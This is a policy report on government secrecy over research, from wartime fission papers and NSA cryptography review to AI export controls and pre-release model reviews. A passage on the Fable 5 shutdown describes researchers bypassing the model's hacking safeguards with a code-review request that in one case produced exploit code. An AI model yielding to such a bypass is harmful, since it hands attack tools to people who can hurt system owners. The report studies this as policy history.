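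The lack of published papers also revealed information. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" of American scientific publications and said the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little unclassified research was left. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then an army lieutenant, noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear topics had vanished from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a nuclear weapon and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one.

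Besides Flerov's letter, Stalin had warnings from Soviet intelligence, which also found out about the Western work. Earlier openness had helped the Soviets too. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) argued for military use of atomic energy based on research mostly published abroad. The censorship kept specific results from Soviet physicists, but it came too late to hide the idea of a bomb, and they learned from it that the Americans took the idea seriously.

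Secrecy also hindered work inside the American bomb project. Its managers told each person only what he needed for his own task, and Quist reports that this significantly delayed it at least once. After the war Congress kept almost all nuclear information secret by making it Restricted Data.

The physicists who withheld their research feared that Germany would misuse it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had helped start Britain's bomb project out of the same fear and later joined the American one. Bostrom and colleagues recount that he left after deciding he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Withholding research from an enemy did not give scientists any say in how their own government used it.

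### Cryptography, from 1977

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who have never met to exchange secret messages. The NSA regarded the technique as classified, although it acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had invented it without access to any secrets.

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published Hellman's papers, to warn that publishing research on encryption could break the law on arms exports. Journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA, but a Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), Stanford's lawyer thought that publication was legal, but advised Hellman to present the work of two of his students himself at a symposium that October, because a professor could better withstand a long court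 case. Hellman did so, and the government took no action.

The NSA had more success with patents, at least for a time. In 1978 it had the Patent Office impose secrecy on an encryption device invented by the computer scientist George Davida, and he could have gone to prison for describing it. The order ended after protests, having lasted about two months. But according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), six orders on cryptographic inventions from more than 40 years earlier were still in force.

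Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, wanted a law to restrict cryptographic research, but an internal NSA history calls the bill "dead on arrival". He then turned to a voluntary system, which began in 1981. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) explains how it worked. The NSA invited authors to send it their papers when submitting them to a journal. It could ask for changes or a delay, and would explain why as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director chose two members and the president's science adviser chose three. Authors and journals were free to ignore the result.

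By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It raised concerns about two of them and settled both to everyone's satisfaction. The review therefore withheld almost nothing and seems to have hindered researchers little. But the group that designed it had no security clearances and could not judge whether secrecy was necessary. The House Committee on Government Operations complained that the public members had accepted "unnameable threats" on faith. Davida, a member of the group, voted against the plan partly because he feared it would lead to compulsory review.

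Accounts differ on whether the review ended. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent long-term chilling effect on research. Corrigan-Gibbs writes that it lasted for a decade, and that Inman remembered it falling apart as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Perhaps researchers stopped sending in papers but nobody formally ended the system.

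It had worked in unusual conditions. Wallerstein noted that only a few dozen people did this research and published fewer than 100 papers a year. Few of the papers caused any problem, and the NSA had the expertise to tell which ones did. These conditions disappeared as banks, software companies and eventually everyone on the internet came to need encryption.

The NSA also misjudged the risks. Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreigners had adopted strong encryption more slowly than he expected, so publication harmed eavesdropping less than he had feared. By 2014 he wished that good encryption had spread faster, citing the theft of F-35 fighter jet designs. Hellman had warned in 1977 that weak commercial encryption was a threat to national security.

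The NSA's judgement was hard to trust because it had to both protect American messages and read foreign ones. In the 1970s it persuaded IBM to shorten the key in a national encryption standard, which made messages easier to break for anyone with enough computing power. Researchers are not impartial either. Hellman has said that in the heat of the dispute he followed his ego instead of trying to work out what was right.

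### Bird flu, from 2011

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, created versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 rarely infected people, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died.

That December a US advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to share the full versions with scientists who needed them, such as those in countries with outbreaks, who could have used them to watch for the dangerous mutations in wild viruses. They did not find a workable system. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication,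 and in March the advisory board reversed its position after seeing revised manuscripts. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The journals withheld the details for about six months and then released them to everyone. The delay did little to reduce any danger, and it kept any useful details from the people tracking the virus. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's model, neither publishing nor withholding is clearly better, because an attacker would have needed a good laboratory and considerable skill, but health authorities could not have produced and distributed a new vaccine quickly. There is no public evidence that anyone misused the papers, or that knowledge of the mutations stopped an outbreak.

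The dispute also came late, because the viruses already existed and Fouchier had spoken about his results at a conference. US policymakers have since focused more on whether scientists should do such experiments at all. Flu researchers themselves announced a 60-day pause in January 2012 and extended it to a year. From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It then resumed funding, with each experiment reviewed case by case.

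A broader review policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an order to replace it. The order ended federal funding in countries such as China for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful or contagious. It also suspended federally funded research of this kind in the United States until the White House science office wrote a new policy, which was due within 120 days. *Nature* reported in July that the National Institutes of Health had suspended dozens of studies. The science office missed its deadline in September. Stopping an experiment prevents it from producing dangerous results, which no rule about publication can do. But defenders also lose whatever the experiment would have taught them, and officials have to predict the danger before anyone knows the result. A funding rule also doesn't bind laboratories that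 use private money.

### How AI differs

Far more people could publish dangerous AI research than could publish on fission in 1939 or cryptography in 1977. They work for companies and universities in many countries, and they take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, so a review committee like Breit's could not reach all of them. If 1,000 people knew how to do something dangerous, and each had a 0.1% chance of wrongly revealing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%.

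Other researchers also rediscover AI results quickly. In February 2019 OpenAI decided to delay releasing the full version of its text-writing model GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version that year, partly to show that withholding the original was futile. Withholding a method may therefore delay its spread by only a few months, and the benefit depends on how defenders use that time. If a company tells software makers about a flaw and they repair it before others find it, the delay prevents attacks rather than just postponing them.

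Scarce computing power makes some AI work easier to protect. The students could copy GPT-2 because it was small, but few groups can afford to train a frontier model. In this respect, a frontier model's weights resemble enriched uranium, which was much harder to obtain than knowledge of the physics. But a thief can copy weights, unlike uranium. A published method for training models with less computing power can also make scarce computing power less of a barrier, so such a method may be more dangerous than it looks.

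Criminals and poorer states cannot afford the computing, but the richest companies and governments can train a model or buy access to one.

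## What the law allows a government to classify

Scientists chose to withhold the fission papers of 1940, and cryptographers in the 1980s could ignore the NSA's advice. A government can also make secrecy compulsory, but the US government's main power to do so covers only information that it owns, produces or controls. Private companies do most frontier AI research, so an official who wants to classify their work usually needs one of the few other legal routes.

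### The test in Executive Order 13526

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the rules for most US government secrets. Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information* reprints the order. The order still defined the classification system in August 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The office is part of the National Archives and supervises classification across the executive branch.

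An official can classify information only if it meets four conditions. The official must hold "original classification authority", which belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and people to whom they delegate it. The government must own or control the information, have produced it, or have had someone else produce it. The information must concern one of eight subjects. Finally, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause.

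The eight subjects are military plans and weapons, information from foreign governments, intelligence and cryptology, foreign relations, the protection of nuclear materials, weapons of mass destruction, scientific or economic matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security. Almost any government work on frontier AI would fit one of them, so ownership limits what can be classified much more than subject does.

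Information is classified as Confidential if its release is expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official who classifies it also sets a date or event at which the secrecy ends. The usual limit is ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information. Nothing may stay secret indefinitely, but agencies can get exemptions that keep some records closed for 50 years or more.

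Few people can make these original classification decisions, but many apply them. Anyone who copies or summarises a secret document has to carry its markings over to the new one, which is called derivative classification. Officials made 39,240 original decisions in fiscal year 2016 and about 55.2 million derivative ones, or roughly 1,400 for each original decision, according to Price (2017), in *National Archives*. If an official decided that all tests of AI hacking skill were secret, that decision could cover thousands of later documents whose writers never considered whether secrecy was necessary.

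Two of the order's prohibitions matter especially for AI. Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. They also may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

The first bar depends on the official's purpose, so a document that reveals illegal surveillance can stay secret if releasing it would also expose an intelligence source. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Someone who sues for a document under the Freedom of Information Act can ask a judge to check its classification, but judges usually defer to the agency.

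People with clearance can challenge a classification, and agencies are not allowed to punish them for it. Few such challenges reach the government's appeals panel. The panel decided one in fiscal year 2024, brought by someone at the NSA, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). It upheld the classification but told the NSA to mark more precisely which parts were classified.

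### Nuclear information that is secret from birth

The ownership rule does not apply to nuclear weapons information. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data means all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material in them, or the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Quist explains that such information is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever creates it, without any official's decision. A physicist without clearance who worked out a bomb design at home would not break the Act by doing so, but could not lawfully show the design to a colleague and might not be allowed to keep it.

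Officials have mostly used this power by asking for cooperation. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article about the hydrogen bomb. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium, and they did.

Rules from 1998 made the power harder to use against private people by requiring the energy secretary or deputy secretary to decide personally, and in writing, that privately created information is Restricted Data. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the idea that such information is secret without any decision. The first such decision, in 2001, concerned SILEX, a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

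### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can apply to any invention for which someone seeks a US patent. The Patent Office screens applications and shows sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the commissioner of patents must order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government has no property interest in it. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed every year for as long as it says the national interest requires.

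An inventor who breaks a secrecy order can lose the patent, pay a fine of up to $10,000 and spend two years in prison, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. Inventors can claim compensation, but they have to prove what they would have earned from an invention they could not show to customers.

At the end of fiscal year 2025, 6,543 secrecy orders were in force, according to qav2's *Your patent sucks*, a video transcript. That figure is plausible because the Patent Office counted 6,471 a year earlier (Aftergood, *Invention Secrecy Activity*). Most orders go to government employees and contractors. Private inventors received 18 in fiscal year 2025, and between 0 and 29 in each of the previous five years.

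The orders also differ in severity. According to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the mildest kind permits wide use of the invention and mainly prevents unlawful exports, while another requires the inventor to treat the application like any other classified document. Of the 356 new orders in fiscal year 2024, 145 were of the mildest kind.

Inventors cannot easily predict which ideas will attract an order because the government has not released its current criteria (Federation of American Scientists, 2018). *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes a list from 1971 that included inflatable boats and solar generators, and notes that the government has blacked out almost all of the later lists it has released. An AI company can avoid the problem by not applying for a patent, and many companies already prefer to keep their training methods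 as trade secrets.

### Secrecy by agreement

More often, AI companies come under secrecy rules by agreeing to them. When a company works for an agency, the agency can classify the results because the company produced them for the government. A company that receives classified information must protect it as strictly as the government would. If a contractor's employees create something they believe should be classified, they must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide.

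Employees with clearance sign agreements not to reveal secrets, and courts enforce them. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he published without the agency's review. The government did not argue that the book revealed any secrets. An AI engineer who returns to ordinary research after working at an agency may find it hard to tell which ideas are safe to publish.

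### The policy on fundamental research

In 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government should classify it rather than impose a vaguer restriction, although other laws still apply. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed the policy in 2001.

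The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It expressly distinguishes this from proprietary research, so it protects universities much better than companies. An AI company that keeps its methods from competitors can hardly claim that protection.

### When a court may stop publication

The First Amendment limits the government's power over private research, whatever legal route the government takes. US courts presume that a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, even though they were classified and came from the government's own files. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) states that such a ban is lawful only if the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to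 public safety. The Court's standard example of such speech, from 1931, is publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

In 1979, at the government's request, a federal judge in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb while the case continued. Howard Morland had written the article from public sources and interviews. The government conceded that much of the science was public but argued that nobody had put these concepts together before. Others then published essentially the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. Quist writes that this was the only time the government had gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party who refused to comply. No higher court has therefore decided whether the government can suppress ideas that a private person worked out independently.

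Courts have also rarely ruled on whether patent secrecy orders are constitutional. Nestor describes a 2015 case in which the inventors of a defence against heat-seeking missiles argued that a secrecy order had violated their freedom of speech. The Air Force replied that the order was no longer in effect, so the inventors had no continuing injury for the court to remedy, and the judge agreed. If inventors sue while an order is still in effect, the government can argue that the case itself would reveal state secrets.

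### Is software speech, and are weights?

A computer program can both communicate ideas to a reader and instruct a machine. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student when he first challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour, holding that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was expression in this setting and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint. The decision is not binding, because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

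*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges weighing the government's reasons for restricting code should also consider what it can do.

Neither case settles whether a model's weights are speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights. People don't communicate ideas by giving each other trillions of numbers, and the numbers serve as instructions for a machine. One argument for protecting weights is that a language model exists to produce language, and the Supreme Court has protected the right to receive speech as well as to speak. Another is that researchers publish weights for others to study, much as they might publish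 a dataset.

If model weights are not speech, Congress could restrict their release much as it restricts dangerous products. If they are speech, the government would need a much stronger justification, although Mark and Scher expect that courts would still accept a licensing system with proper procedural safeguards. Either way, an agency would need a law authorizing it to act.

### Three pieces of AI work

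**A training method from a private laboratory.** Suppose a company discovers how to train a frontier model with a tenth of the usual computing power. Foreign rivals would want the method, but Executive Order 13526 does not cover it, because the government neither owns nor controls it. It is not nuclear information, and the government could impose a secrecy order only if the company applied for a patent. The government could classify the method if the company had developed it under a defence contract. If the company had such a contract but made the discovery with its own money, the government's power to classify it would be in doubt and would depend largely on the contract's wording.

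A government laboratory might also discover the method independently. The government could then keep its own account secret while the company remained free to publish, as happened with Diffie and Hellman's encryption technique. Congress could try to prevent such publication with a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but Mark and Scher think courts would treat the law as a classic prior restraint. The government would struggle to show an immediate threat, because a reader of the paper would still have to build a model before anyone could misuse it. An informal request not to publish might work better, especially if the company depended on government contracts.

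If a chatbot gives a user a workable design for part of a nuclear bomb, the design is probably Restricted Data, even if the model assembled it entirely from public sources. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, draw this conclusion from the *Progressive* case. They also suggest that if a company publishes a model's weights and people can extract the design from them, the weights might be Restricted Data too. If the company keeps the weights private and filters the answers, perhaps only the answers would be.

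It is less clear who would be breaking the law. The criminal penalties apply only to someone who intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe the data will be used to do so. A company that had published warnings about this risk might find it harder to plead ignorance, which gives companies a reason to publish fewer warnings. Under a 1998 rule, a senior official must also personally decide whether to classify privately created information. And a model may produce a design that is wrong, so someone with clearance has to check it before anyone knows whether it is dangerous.

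**A government test of a model's hacking skill** is the easiest of the three to classify. The government produces the results, they concern a system's capabilities, and an official can readily describe the damage if the results show attackers which methods work. The same reasoning covers the test questions and the pass mark, as with the secret benchmark under Executive Order 14409. But an agency could not lawfully classify a result just because it embarrassed the agency or a favoured supplier. The classification order also tells officials to put secrets in a separate annex where feasible, so that the rest of a report can circulate.

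If the government classifies its test of a company's model, the model itself does not become secret, and the company can still publish its own tests of it. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) describes President Trump's June 2026 order on AI, which asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government before release. An agency may control the copy it receives, but this probably gives it no control over the original. However, if the agency shares its findings with the company's cleared staff, those staff may be unable to warn customers.

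### Britain and China

British secrecy law mainly covers people who work for the state. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials and government contractors to disclose certain information. Prosecutors usually have to prove that the disclosure was damaging, unless the person served in the intelligence agencies. The Act has no public-interest defence. The National Security Act 2023 covers more private work because it also punishes people who obtain or disclose trade secrets for a foreign power. The government can also keep patent applications secret. A private British laboratory that wants to publish its own training method is therefore in much the same position as an American one, but without First Amendment protection.

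China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, gives the government much broader power to classify information. State secrets can include information about science, technology and economic development, even if the government does not own it. The revision also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if disclosed. Chinese courts cannot strike down a law as unconstitutional, so a researcher there could not bring a case like Bernstein's.

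### What classification costs

Classification reduces the number of people who can find mistakes. Normally only US citizens can get a clearance, which excludes many researchers at American AI companies and universities. If an agency's test of a model has a flaw, the outside specialist most likely to notice it may never see the test.

Information also tends to stay secret longer than it should. The Public Interest Declassification Board complains in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that some records of the commission that investigated the 11 September 2001 attacks are still secret, against the commission's wishes. The secret records include a 7,000-word summary of intelligence from before the attacks and 17 interview transcripts.

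The appeals panel is a very slow remedy. In fiscal year 2024 it decided 14 requests to release documents, closed another 44 without a decision and received 34 new ones, with about 1,200 waiting. At that rate it would need 50 years to clear the backlog. By August 2026 the backlog was still above 1,200, and the Information Security Oversight Office blamed more than half of it on agencies that had missed their deadlines. The office has introduced procedures that should let the panel settle similar appeals together and send neglected ones back to agencies.

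Such delays are especially harmful in AI, where a test result may be of little use to an attacker after a year or two. Under the usual ten-year limit, a result that an agency classified in 2016, three years before OpenAI announced GPT-2, would have stayed secret until 2026. The public would learn how the government had judged a model long after anyone could use the information to question a contract or a policy.

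Nobody knows exactly how much information the government over-classifies, or keeps secret without a good reason. In fiscal year 2024, the appeals panel examined 33 documents, released 20 in full and six in part, and upheld the secrecy of seven. But people choose which documents to appeal, so these are not typical. The Information Security Oversight Office also found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents it inspected that year. The most common error was a missing list of sources, which does not show that the document should have been public. Its findings about the guides that tell officials what to classify are more worrying, because people copy any mistake in a guide into many documents. Eight of the nine guides it examined were deficient in some way, and three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much to the user's judgement.

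AI may shorten some of the delays. By June 2024 the State Department had used it to help review 450,000 old diplomatic cables for release. AI makes it easier to review records whose secrecy is due to end, but an agency can still refuse to release records of a recent programme it wants to keep secret.

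## How export controls and pre-release reviews restrict AI models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took Anthropic's model Fable 5 off the market with a private letter about exports. The government could not have classified the model, because it did not own or control it. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which invites companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release. That review is officially voluntary, but it is harder to decline when the same government can also impose an export control.

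### When using a model counts as an export

US export rules cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. A company needs a licence to send a controlled item abroad. It may also need one to share controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States, because the rules treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. If a model's weights are controlled, an American company could need a licence before a Canadian engineer in its California office works on them.

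Most controls appear in published rules that apply to everyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the system within the Commerce Department, can also tell a single company, in an unpublished "is informed" letter, that certain exports now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used these letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. Three other departments review ordinary licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need their formal approval, according to S&P Global (2026).

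A foreign customer who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt to a server, where the model runs, and receives only the answer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

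Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts that giving someone access to a model releases it. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of this. But people can also reverse engineer a program from its object code, the form a computer runs, and the rules do not treat sharing object code with a foreign national as a deemed export.

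The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers are controlled technology if they contain what someone needs to develop a controlled item. In June, Commerce instead put the licence requirement on the models themselves, an approach Mayer Brown calls novel.

### Why published weights are exempt

Export rules do not apply to software and information that are already public. If a developer posts a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody needs a licence to send them abroad. The exemption protects free speech, and requiring a licence for something anyone can copy would achieve little.

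Export control works best on models that companies keep on their own servers, because the Commerce Department could shut off a closed model that has safeguards in one evening but has no comparable way to recall open weights. The January 2025 rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced models also exempted published weights, and the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025.

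Commerce could try to send a letter before a developer posts the weights. It would then have to defend a ban on publication, and a court might have to decide whether weights are speech. Commerce could also narrow the exemption, which rests partly on its own regulations, but the narrower version would still have to comply with the First Amendment.

According to the Harvard Law Review, the exemption might have helped Anthropic too, because Fable 5 was so widely available. Commerce's own theory strengthens this argument, even though customers could use the model but not copy it. If letting people send prompts to a model releases it to them, then opening it to the whole public looks a lot like publishing it.

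### How Commerce shut off Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong protections against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and, like the earlier Mythos Preview, went only to vetted defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and testers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

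Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

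Lutnick relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, and on a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials feared those services could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives this fear some basis, but it knows of no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

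The letter did not describe the security flaw. Anthropic said on 12 June that the technique essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested could write the same exploit.

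If these results are right, the control denied foreign spies little that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot to lose, but the government has not published any evidence against the results. Kessler told the House committee that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. He said this kind of assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing centre. Anthropic says CAISI researchers later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

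The administration objected partly to Anthropic's conduct, believing that the company had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Officials could also reasonably worry that a technique with one harmless result might produce a dangerous one after more work. That would justify asking for a quick repair, and perhaps a short pause if the company refused. In a letter from Representative Liccardo's office (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether Commerce had made such a request before it acted. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them by the same standard.

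Many network defenders also objected. On 14 June Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter calling on the government to lift the control. Its main argument, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, was that the jailbreak only let people review code for flaws, which defenders need to do faster than their adversaries. The letter added that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

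Even some opponents of the control criticized the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, complained that some signatories now played down hacking abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded a security company, pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos 5 anyway. But they had been able to use Fable 5, and Commerce had taken away both models.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick approved a list of organisations that could use Mythos 5, and allowed their foreign employees and Anthropic's to use it too. Axios reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June a further letter ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became publicly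 available again on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of US organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed adding others.

In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. It promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a significant amount of computing power. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but Anthropic was negotiating while its best products were off the market.

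The controls ended before any court settled whether Commerce had the power to impose them. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left little for a judge to decide. The export-control statute also exempts most Commerce decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

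### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers a much wider group of models than the June letter, but it addresses only the danger from their cyber capabilities. Section 3 requires several agencies to create a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at cyber operations, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not mention biological weapons or surveillance.

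Under the order, the director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That phrase may refer to where the threshold lies, to whether a particular model passes it, or to both. The preceding sentence of the order also lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". In a letter from his office (2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd reads the order as leaving the decision about sharing to the NSA director too.

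The agencies then had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a company can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The period is tied to that release, although people often describe it as 30 days before public release. The public may get the model after the partners do, so the whole delay could be longer than a month.

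The company and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of organisations that should get better defensive tools. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners and no deadline for giving everyone else access, and organisations left off the list have no right to an explanation.

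The order states that nothing in Section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not have created such a requirement by order anyway, because it would need a law from Congress and the order cites no specific law that would support it.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees a "stark contradiction" between this clause and the control that Commerce imposed on Fable 5 ten days later. There may be no legal contradiction, because the clause limits only what Section 3 authorises, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export control. Still, a company would have been wrong to read the clause as a promise that it could release a model without permission.

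### What has happened in practice

Pre-release testing began before June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements that gave Commerce's standards agency, of which CAISI is part, access to major models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release. In June, the government also began to influence who could use a finished model.

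On 26 June, the day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that began "Bad news". OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

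OpenAI agreed to the delay, which lasted about two weeks. But the government made its request while Fable 5 was still off the market, so OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

The public also began to learn less about the government's tests. CAISI had published several evaluations, including one of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, but the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told it to stop publishing its findings. Budd supports a role for the NSA, but responded to the report in a letter of 26 June, arguing that publishing tests helps other researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

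The administration finished the framework by 3 August and planned to discuss it with companies the next day. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News) reported that an official confirmed this but gave no details. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that three people familiar with the policy said it would apply to the top models of US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic but exempt open-weight models.

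Senators and outside organisations called for the framework to be published. In a letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026), five Democratic senators asked on 3 August for the standards, the legal authority, the officials responsible and the means of appeal. They allowed for a classified annex but wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days. In a letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 28 organisations asked President Trump on 9 September to release the framework. The organisations came from both the left and the right (Gold, 2026), and included Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for less regulation, and Public Citizen, which usually wants more.

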